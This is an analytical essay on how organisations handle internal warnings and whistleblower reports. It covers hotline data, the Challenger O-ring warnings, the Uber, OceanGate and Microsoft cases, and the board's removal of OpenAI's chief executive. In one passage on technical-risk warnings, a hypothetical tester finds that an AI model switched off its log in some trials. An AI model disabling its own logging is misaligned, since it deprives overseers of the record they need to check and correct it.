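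But a company with good managers might have both employees who trust it enough to report problems and fewer problems worth suing over, even if its hotline has little effect. According to the same article, heavy users of hotlines tend to be older and more profitable, which could also affect lawsuits. Stubben and Welch used regression to adjust for differences like these, but they could adjust only for what had been measured. The finding therefore doesn't establish that a hotline campaign would lower a company's settlements by 20 percent. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in publicizing the finding, although academics did the analysis and a peer-reviewed journal published it.

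Better evidence would come from promoting the hotline heavily at some randomly chosen offices and not at others. If the promoted offices got more reports and then fewer lawsuits than the others, the drop in lawsuits could be attributed to the hotline.

The records also can't include reports that never got through. Soltes observed in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that little was known about how well hotlines work beyond a few anecdotes. Several American agencies, including the SEC and the IRS, had opened their own hotlines partly because they were concerned that companies' systems might fail to detect misconduct or answer inquiries. Sending trial reports is a more direct way to test a hotline. If Larkfield's compliance officer submits an invented complaint on a Friday night and nobody has replied by the following Friday, the officer has learned that a complaint can go unanswered for a week,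 which a chart of reports received could not show.

### Second-hand reports

Investigators prefer first-hand accounts, and an American government form used to require them. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies told employees that a complaint based on second-hand knowledge could not be passed on under the whistleblower law. In *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Stubben and Welch compared the two kinds of report in the NAVEX data for 2004 to 2017 and found that management was 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one.

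That is a relative difference. If managers substantiated 34 percent of first-hand reports, for example, they would substantiate about 50 percent of second-hand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes second-hand reports in data from the same years as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated. This larger figure might come from comparing odds instead of probabilities, since the odds in the example nearly double, from 34:66 to 50:50. The direction is the same in both accounts, but anyone quoting the size of the effect should say which figure they mean.

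Stubben and Welch suggest two reasons for the result. People who know about misconduct first-hand may have taken part in it and be afraid to come forward, so a colleague reports it instead. People are also more likely to complain about something petty, such as a coworker moving a stapler, when it happens to them than when it happens to someone else. A former compliance officer at Siemens and Danaher told them that a second-hand report usually meant there was a real problem.

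Second-hand reports are also more often about accounting or business integrity than first-hand reports are, according to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019). Investigators may find it easier to confirm a false expense claim from the records than a manager's rudeness in a meeting. A fair test therefore has to compare reports on the same subject.

*Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) combined more than two million hotline reports with a series of experiments on how managers judge credibility. Managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but believed that people would pass on only legitimate concerns about others. Another explanation, therefore, is that the managers who decide whether a report is substantiated may be giving second-hand reporters more credit than their evidence deserves. According to Harvard Business Review, managers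 claim to do the opposite, so asking them about their standards would not reveal this.

These explanations are hard to separate using the verdicts alone. A company could test them by removing all mention of whether the reporter was a direct witness from a sample of closed cases, then giving the sample to an outside reviewer. If second-hand reports still held up more often, the difference would be in the evidence. Stubben and Welch provide one piece of support that doesn't depend on managers' verdicts. They found that companies with more second-hand reports had fewer lawsuits and fines. This finding has the same weakness as their earlier result, since well-run companies may get more reports of both kinds.

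These results are consistent with the investigators' rule that a second-hand account should be traced to its source. The hotline records track which reports led to a substantiated case, and an investigator who receives a second-hand report normally then looks for first-hand evidence. Triage staff who reject reports as hearsay are applying a rule meant for findings to the decision whether to investigate.

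### What a substantiation rate measures

A CFO magazine article about the 2019 comparison, by the same researchers, described second-hand reports as almost 50 percent more likely to be substantiated and "in other words" 50 percent more credible. Equating the two assumes that the company's conclusions were correct. A substantiation rate depends not only on how many reports were true, but also on how thoroughly the company investigated, what evidence remained, how strict its standard was, and who decided.

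Suppose two companies each get 100 reports and neither upholds a false one. At the first, 60 of the reports are true and investigators confirm half of them. At the second, 30 are true and investigators confirm them all. Both companies have a substantiation rate of 30 percent, even though the first received twice as many true reports.

Comparisons within one company can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of Larkfield's named reports and half of its anonymous reports are true. Investigators confirm 40 of every 100 named reports but only 25 of every 100 anonymous ones, because they can more easily ask named reporters for details. An executive who sees these figures may conclude that anonymous reporters are less truthful and give their reports less attention, which would further lower the confirmation rate for anonymous reports.

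Figures from government agencies raise similar problems. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that the US Labor Department's safety agency, which handles retaliation complaints under many whistleblower laws, dismissed 56 percent of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. Some of those employees may have suffered retaliation but been unable to show that a report contributed to it. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. That ratio, about one award per 530 tips, doesn't measure how many tips were true, because an award requires a successful case with a large enough penalty, and most of the 47 had probably sent their tips years earlier.

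A company can learn more by tracking what happened at each step of a case than by combining different outcomes under "unsubstantiated." If many anonymous cases end as "inconclusive" because the reporter never answered a message, Larkfield should fix the message system. If the records contradicted the reports, it has better grounds for doubting them.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Hotline records cover people who used the official channel, while Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers who became publicly known. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers, and researched most of them for 90 minutes to three hours each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Seven involved fraud and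 six safety violations.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report inside the organization, but at least 25 made their last one outside it. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Between 17 and 20 (57 to 67 percent) suffered retaliation. The count is a range because the sources were unclear in three cases. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust firing, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of at least five.

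Only four of these whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. In the old benchmark, by contrast, more than half of hotline reports were anonymous. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to how the cases were chosen, since a person who stays anonymous seldom gets on a list of notable whistleblowers. They attribute it partly to stress, which may have kept people from thinking about how to protect themselves.

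The retaliation figure has the same problem, and it is more likely to mislead an employee who is deciding whether to speak. Suppose 1,000 people report concerns inside their companies and 100 of them suffer retaliation. Twenty of those 100 become well known, perhaps because they sue or talk to a reporter out of desperation, and so do 12 of the other 900. The retaliation rate is 63 percent among the 32 well-known cases, but 10 percent among everyone who reported a concern. Older studies by Near and Miceli, cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues, found retaliation rates from 6 to 38 percent.

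Beri and Baker acknowledge that their cases are famous and that all of them are successes, meaning that the report eventually had an effect. They have no cases in which somebody saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. They tried to compensate by recording what happened at earlier stages, when many of the 30 had failed to get results, and by noting what colleagues who stayed silent had faced. These comparisons help in understanding a particular case, but they can't show what makes a report succeed.

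The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, looked at lawsuits filed since 2007 under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Orr, writing for the group, reports that 89.7 percent of the employees who sued had first reported the problem internally, compared with half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. The two samples contain mostly different kinds of cases. A fifth of Beri and Baker's cases involved intelligence agencies, where some people went straight to the press, while an employee reporting billing fraud has an obvious person to tell at work.

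Both figures undermine the idea that whistleblowers typically report externally without giving their employer a chance to act, the second much more strongly. But they can't show how often internal reporting works, because an employee who warned her manager and saw the problem fixed quickly wouldn't file a lawsuit or appear on Wikipedia.

### Forecasts of technical risk

Almost all of this evidence is about conduct. In the Hamburg experiment, an investigation could establish whether the employer had broken the law. The chief auditors read about accounting fraud, which they knew well and which leaves records. Larkfield's tester, by contrast, is reporting something that hasn't happened yet, and the people judging her memo may disagree about whether her test is good.

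The hotline data don't fill this gap. The safety category covers 8.1 percent of reports, but Stubben and Welch had no access to what people wrote, so they couldn't distinguish a report that a guardrail was missing from a prediction that a product would fail. "Substantiated" would also mean little for the tester. An investigator could confirm from the test records in an hour that the model switched off the log in three of 200 trials. The company could then close the case as substantiated and launch the model without anyone deciding whether the problem was dangerous.

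Waiting to count how many warnings came true would not help either. Suppose 20 testers at different companies each warn that a launch has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and all 20 are right about the odds. On average, there will be one accident. A manager looking back over the records would see 19 false alarms and might decide that testers exaggerate. The warnings can only be judged fairly as a group, by checking whether accidents followed about 5 percent of the time, and few companies will ever have enough warnings to do that.

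Some findings about people may also apply to technical results, but with different consequences. If managers suspect first-hand reporters of self-interest, they may suspect a tester of wanting a bigger budget for her team, and find the same warning more convincing from a colleague in another department. That would be a serious mistake, because the colleague may leave out the details needed to repeat the trial.

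Larkfield could test how it handles such warnings by putting a known fault into a test copy of a model, asking an employee to report the symptoms through the normal channel, and recording how long the report took to reach someone with authority over the launch. It could include the reporter's name in only half of the reports, or vary whether the reporter had run the test personally, to see whether those details changed the response. Unlike a hotline record, this experiment would start with a warning that the company knew was correct.

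## Engineers' warnings about dangerous products

Some warnings about dangerous products come to light only after a disaster, when an inquiry can collect the memos, question witnesses under oath and work out who knew what, and when. Employees gave written or repeated warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a death caused by an Uber self-driving car in 2018, the breach of American government networks discovered in 2020, and the implosion of the submersible Titan in 2023.

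### Boisjoly's memo

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first. If both failed, burning gas would cut through the side of the booster.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after exceptionally cold weather in Florida. When Thiokol's engineers took the recovered boosters apart, they found that gas had blown past the first O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. On a flight that April, the first O-ring in a different type of joint, near the nozzle, never sealed, and gas eroded the second.

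Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, on July 31. The copy published by the Online Ethics Center lists four other recipients. Boisjoly warned that if the April failure happened in a joint between segments, whether the joint held would be "a jump ball" and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work on the problem full time. In his account at the center, he recalled that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it before the accident.

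Boisjoly's report was good by investigators' standards. He dated it, explained how the failure would happen, and sent it to someone who could act. Lund agreed to his request for a team to work on the problem, and the team first met on August 15. But on October 1 Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team "by every possible means". Because Boisjoly had not asked Thiokol to stop the flights, the company could agree to his request while the flights continued.

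The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had also objected to the joint in writing in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to their objections. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Richard Cook, who worked on NASA's budget, wrote in July 1985 that possible failure of the seals was compromising flight safety.

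That same month Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", meaning the O-ring problem should stop a launch unless someone resolved it or justified flying anyway. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although his colleagues were still trying to fix it. He told the Commission he did this "because I was asked to do it."

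### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah went through 13 charts, some handwritten, in a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings reached at least 53°F.

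George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

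Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the joint again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. The managers also had an engineering argument, which was that O-rings with cuts more than twice as deep as the worst flight damage in that type of joint had still sealed in tests. Then the senior executive in the room, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. Thiokol told NASA that its data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Nobody spoke when NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

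A contractor normally has to show that its hardware is ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that the reverse was true that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His team could not prove "absolutely" that the motor wouldn't work, so it dropped its objection to the launch. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), in an article written with Boisjoly, quote Russell as saying that the discussion had seemed to him much like an ordinary readiness review, but they still conclude that NASA shifted the burden of proof.

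No engineer could have met that burden. The boosters had six joints between segments, and on the flight one failed and five held. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of them. Yet if each joint had only a 5 percent chance of failing in such cold, and the joints were independent, the chance that at least one would fail was about 26 percent. By the threshold formula, that risk would easily justify a short delay.

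The two sides may also have had different delays in mind. In a conference earlier that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day. Mulloy worried about a permanent 53-degree limit, which he said might prevent NASA from launching until April. A request to postpone this one launch and settle the limit afterward would have been much easier for NASA to grant.

The officials with final authority never heard the argument because Reinartz decided not to take it to them. Late that night he and Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, about rough seas that might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

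The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

### What the earlier flights showed

NASA's flight records contained much stronger evidence about temperature than the engineers presented. The Commission counted the flights with O-ring "distress", which meant erosion, escaping gas or excessive heating:

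| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with distress |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Seven of the 24 flights had distress. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.33 percent,

or about one in 300. The boosters from one warm flight sank, so nobody knows the condition of their O-rings. Leaving that flight out raises the figure to 0.40 percent, and counting it as damaged raises it to 0.66 percent.

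The one-in-300 figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the people who chose the dividing line had already seen the results. Still, someone who tried ten dividing lines would have at most about a 3 percent chance of finding a split this extreme by luck. The figures are much less useful for predicting what would happen at 29°F, which was 24 degrees colder than any earlier flight. They also measure damage, and none of the 24 flights had ended in disaster.

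The seven damaged flights took place at 53 to 75°F and show no clear trend on their own. The pattern in this calculation appears only after adding the 17 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above. Thiokol's charts linked damage and temperature for just two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. That made Thiokol's case easy to rebut, and somebody pointed out during the conference that gas had escaped on a warm day too.

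### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts. He argued that they had the right theory about the cold but failed to show cause and effect together. If they had plotted damage against temperature for all 24 flights in a single graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

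Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn that graph. They knew the O-ring temperatures for only the two flights on their charts. In September, Boisjoly had requested launch temperatures and other data but received nothing. Even with air temperatures, someone would have had to calculate how cold the rings were on each flight.

"Representation and Misrepresentation: Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger" also accuses Tufte of measuring the wrong thing. He combined several kinds of O-ring damage into one score, but the engineers feared that a stiff, cold ring would fail to seal and let gas through. On the flight at 53°F, escaping gas had blackened the grease around 80 degrees of arc on one joint and 110 degrees on another. At 75°F, it had left a light gray trace over 30 to 40 degrees of arc. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and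 then moved the plates apart. The ring lost contact with the plate for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, the O-rings had held in four test motors fired on the ground with the rings at 47 to 50°F.

Their last objection, that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, is less convincing because the Commission's own count splits the flights in the same way, and the Commission describes the temperatures behind that count as O-ring temperatures.

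Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is persuasive about the missing data. It is unfair to fault engineers for omitting figures they had asked for and not received. Tufte is right about how much the figures would have helped, since the engineers needed the data on undamaged flights to answer the point about the warm flight. The organizations that held the records were at fault. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done the analysis.

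A graph might not have stopped the launch. *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course note, argues that bad decision-making can override good data analysis, and that Tufte's graph relies on finding a pattern in very few data points. Managers who wanted proof of failure could have dismissed the graph for that reason. It also would have appeared in the same conference, where neither Aldrich nor his superiors could have seen it.

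Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made an argument that didn't require a graph. As he understood it, the booster was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. He told the NASA managers beside him that he could see why they questioned a limit of 53°F, but not how they could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald thought this was absurd, since so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours of extreme cold. His argument returned the burden of proof to whoever wanted to fly outside the tested range, where it belonged. But Thiokol's managers in Utah were off the line when he made it.

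### An email at Uber

Robbie Miller managed testing operations in Uber's self-driving unit. On March 13, 2018, shortly before he left for another job, he sent what Fortune (2018) described as an 890-word email about safety. According to Gizmodo Australia, it went to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who headed the unit, and the unit's vice president of software.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), Miller wrote that the unit had damaged a car about every other day in February, and that one collision per 15,000 miles was too many. He also criticized the training and behavior of the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel in case the software failed. Smart Cities Dive reported that he listed incidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. He proposed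 putting a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

Uber could have checked these claims against its logs in an afternoon. Damage every other day in February would mean about 14 incidents, and at one incident per 15,000 miles, the fleet would have driven about 210,000 miles that month.

On March 18 one of the cars, with a single backup driver, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and inadequate safety culture, problems similar to those Miller had described. After the email became public, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road safely, according to the BBC's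 *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*.

Five days was too short to investigate the driver program properly, but the company could have parked the cars in that time, or put two people in some of them and parked the rest. A second person might have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone. Miller's case is weaker evidence that the company was unwilling to act than it first appears, because the crash came before anyone could tell what the recipients of his warning would eventually do.

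### An inspection at OceanGate

OceanGate built the Titan submersible to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, wrote an inspection report on the Titan in January 2018. In a later court filing, he said he had asked for a scan to look for flaws in the carbon-fiber hull and had objected that the viewport's manufacturer would certify it only to 1,300 meters. OceanGate fired him and then sued him, arguing that he wasn't an engineer and that judging the Titan's engineering wasn't his job.

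Lochridge also complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing five people, including Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive.

The U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of a two-year inquiry in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection among the main causes, and the chair of the inquiry called the deaths preventable. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that former employees had testified that the company silenced its critics. Lochridge told the inquiry that it was "inevitable something was going to happen".

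The inquiry also found that OSHA had not properly followed up his complaint. According to The Maritime Executive, OceanGate might have complied with the regulations or abandoned the Titanic trips if OSHA had followed up properly and worked with the Coast Guard.

Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which OceanGate replaced after finding a crack in 2019. The replacement was the hull that imploded. His inspection could not have revealed a flaw in the replacement, but his complaint about how the company tested and certified its equipment still applied, since a warning about a missing check can stay valid after a company replaces the part.

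### A security flaw at Microsoft

Andrew Harris investigated break-ins for Microsoft. In 2016, while studying an attack on a large technology company, he found a weakness in a Microsoft product that many organizations used to log employees in, ProPublica reported. An intruder who had taken over a customer's login server could forge credentials and enter the customer's online accounts as any employee.

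Harris repeatedly pressed Microsoft to address the weakness. He proposed a temporary fix, but customers would have had to disable the feature that gave employees access to nearly all their programs with one login, according to ProPublica's article as republished by Asia Times. A product leader answered that acknowledging the problem would shake customers' confidence, and that Microsoft was working on a long-term solution. The company was bidding for a large government cloud contract at the time, according to CPO Magazine's summary.

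Harris warned some sensitive customers himself and helped the New York Police Department apply the fix. He left in August 2020. Within months, American officials confirmed that Russian state hackers had broken into federal agencies, many of them through SolarWinds software. According to ProPublica, the hackers used the flaw Harris had identified to take data from several agencies, including the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

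Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service, as quoted in ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024). Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as a vulnerability. The forgery works only after an intruder has broken into the customer's server, and a security team can reasonably regard that break-in as the real failure. For the customer, though, the weakness gave an intruder who had compromised one server access to everything the organization kept online. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus.

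In 2024 Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in a highly critical government report on a separate intrusion by Chinese hackers in 2023 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). No official inquiry has examined Harris's warnings as the Commission examined Boisjoly's, so the account of what managers told Harris rests mainly on ProPublica's reporting.

### Evidence, authority and will

| Warning | Time before the harm | What the employee asked for | Did it reach someone who could order it? |
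|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly's memo | 6 months | A full-time team | Yes |
| Thiokol's recommendation | About 15 hours | A launch at 53°F or above | It reached NASA's booster managers, but not the top launch officials |
| Miller's email | 5 days | Two people in each car | Yes |
| Lochridge's report | 5 years | A scan of the hull | Yes |
| Harris's warnings | About 4 years | A fix, and meanwhile a warning to customers | Apparently |

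Better evidence had the best chance of changing the outcome at Thiokol. Lund and his managers first accepted the engineers' recommendation, and Hardy said he wouldn't launch without their support. If the engineers could have answered the point about the warm flight, Lund might have held his position. Even then, he would have had to reject NASA's demand for proof.

Lochridge wanted OceanGate to gather better evidence, and the company refused. A chief executive who both designs the product and employs the inspector can reject a report however good it is, so OSHA's failure to follow up mattered a great deal. Microsoft had the technical facts but, according to Harris, objected to the cost of acting on them. More proof that the forgery worked would have done little to change its position. Evidence that an intruder had used the forgery against a customer might have changed it, but such evidence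 is available only after a customer has been attacked.

All four employees asked for something specific, and most of their requests cost far less than abandoning the product. A specific request is easier to recognize on paper than in a meeting. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad could damage the heat-protection tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran its shuttle division from California, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean that the company saw a small additional risk and was not asking him to stop the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but also criticized NASA for again seeming to require proof that a launch was unsafe.

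An employee who thinks ice makes a launch unsafe should say "do not launch until the ice is gone", and then give the reasons. A manager who hears "we can't assure you that it's safe" should ask whether the speaker wants to stop the launch. That question takes a few seconds to ask, but nobody at NASA seems to have asked Rockwell clearly.

### The warnings that leave no inquiry

The ice that Rockwell had warned about did not cause the Challenger accident. If the O-rings that worried Thiokol's engineers had held, NASA would have remembered both warnings as concerns that came to nothing, if it remembered them at all. A day earlier, managers had called off a launch because of high crosswinds. That decision may have saved the crew, or the shuttle may have been fine, but nobody held an inquiry to find out.

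These omissions make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose that over ten years an agency receives 1,000 written objections to launches, of which 10 correctly identify a fault that would kill someone and the rest are wrong. If managers overrule half of each group, five disasters follow, and each inquiry finds a dated memo from an engineer who was right. The managers have also overruled 495 mistaken objections, which no one rereads, so only 1 percent of the overruled objections were correct.

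Hindsight also changes how people read the memos that survive. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned how a historical event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than did people who hadn't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. People who read Boisjoly's memo today know which of the shuttle's many possible faults destroyed it, whereas Lund read it among other engineering problems in the summer of 1985. Hindsight affects witnesses too. The launch director testified, after the accident had killed seven people, that he would have stopped Challenger if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation, and he may well have been right.

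Success can mislead people just as badly. By mid-January 1986 the shuttle had flown safely five times since Boisjoly's memo, and a manager could easily have concluded that Boisjoly had exaggerated the danger. But if the joint had a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight, there would still be a 59 percent chance of five safe flights. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one pull of the trigger and thinks the next will be safer.

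NASA could have learned more from the shuttle flights that landed safely. Thiokol recovered almost all the boosters and took them apart, so its engineers could see how close a seal had come to failing on a flight that everyone else counted as a success. After each flight, they could compare Boisjoly's prediction with the condition of the seals, without waiting for an accident. Uber could have done the same by reviewing every time a backup driver had to take control, which by Miller's count happened every one to three miles.

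## Complaints about chief executives

An engineer with a warning about a rocket seal or a self-driving car can, at least in principle, take it to the chief executive. When the complaint is about the chief executive, only the board has authority over the person accused, and directors get most of their information from that same person.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned to the job five days later. A lawsuit has since made much of their evidence public, so outsiders can check what the directors knew and how they knew it. Three cases from other companies help in judging the directors' actions.

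### Enron, Theranos and McDonald's

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in August 2001, just after the chief executive resigned and Lay took over the job. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Her first letter was unsigned, but she soon came forward and gave Lay a longer memo on how Enron was hiding losses in partnerships backed by its own shares. She asked him not to have Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm, investigate, because it had worked on some of the deals.

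Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, gave Sherron Watkins's complaint about the company's accounting to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. The firm agreed with Enron that it would not second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or analyze each transaction in detail. In October 2001 the firm reported that it saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later. A special committee of Enron's board concluded in 2002 that the scope and nature of the inquiry had "largely predetermined" its result. Watkins was a trained accountant, and she had named the transactions and explained what was wrong with them. More evidence from her would have made no difference, because the lawyers had agreed not to question the auditor's advice.

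Theranos claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, compared its test data with its claims. In one experiment, according to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), the company's devices tested 247 samples, 66 of which were known to be positive for syphilis. The devices detected 65 percent of the positives on the first run and 80 percent on the second, but Theranos reported a rate of 95 percent in its own validation report. At that rate, the devices should have missed about three of the 66 positives, but they missed about 23 on the first run.

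Shultz emailed the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in April 2014. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied scornfully, and Shultz quit. Erika Cheung, who had raised failed quality checks in the laboratory with Balwani, quit the same month. Shultz's grandfather sat on the board and believed Holmes. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found deficiencies that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and the following July the agency moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate. Cheung's evidence was no stronger than when she quit, but the inspectors could examine the laboratory's records without Holmes's permission.

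In October 2019 McDonald's directors learned that the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had had a relationship with an employee by text and video. He denied having a physical relationship with any employee. The board dismissed him "without cause" within weeks, which let him keep severance worth about $40 million. In July 2020 someone reported a relationship with a second employee. This time the company searched its email servers and found explicit photographs of three employees that Easterbrook had sent from his work account to his personal one. The company said when it sued him that he had deleted the emails from his phone, but copies remained on the servers.

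Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could not reasonably claim he had deceived it about evidence it had possessed all along. A judge let the suit continue, and in December 2021 Easterbrook returned shares and cash worth more than $105 million. The first inquiry had found enough evidence to dismiss him, but deciding his severance required a proper search of the servers, which would have cost very little compared with the amount he returned.

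### A memo written at the directors' request

In autumn 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a fast-growing company. The board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, later sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The sworn evidence about Altman's removal comes from that case, *Musk v. Altman*. Witnesses gave it long after the events, and two of the most important witnesses had by then founded rival companies.

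Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that one starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns about Altman. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said that after he discussed Altman with the three independent directors, either all of them or, most likely, just D'Angelo asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote 52 pages in response. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever had already made these accusations to the directors, and he thought they should dismiss Altman.

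Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified at the trial that he had gathered evidence for about a year. In his deposition he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The difference affects how much weight the memo deserves, because a year of contemporaneous notes would be good evidence, whereas a file assembled on request by someone who had already decided on the remedy is closer to a prosecutor's brief.

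Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever and asked how he knew what was in it. The memo said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behavior. Sutskever got this from Murati, who got it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham said publicly in 2024 that the incubator hadn't fired Altman, only asked him to choose between his two jobs. The memo also included a damaging claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer. Sutskever said that this claim also came from Murati and that checking it with Brockman "didn't occur to me".

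The same was true of the memo's section on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, but Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had named several colleagues whom the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know of anyone who had followed this up. One clear exception was his complaint, based on his own experience, that Altman had told him and another senior researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

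When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". This rule is sensible and consistent with the hotline records. The memo was a good reason to open an inquiry, but the directors treated it almost as if it were the findings of a completed one.

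The directors did have other evidence. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati spoke to them herself, and that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Sutskever's account of the Turbo episode came from Murati, so the two were not independent witnesses to it.

### Disappearing email

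Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He sent the board a separate memo about Brockman.

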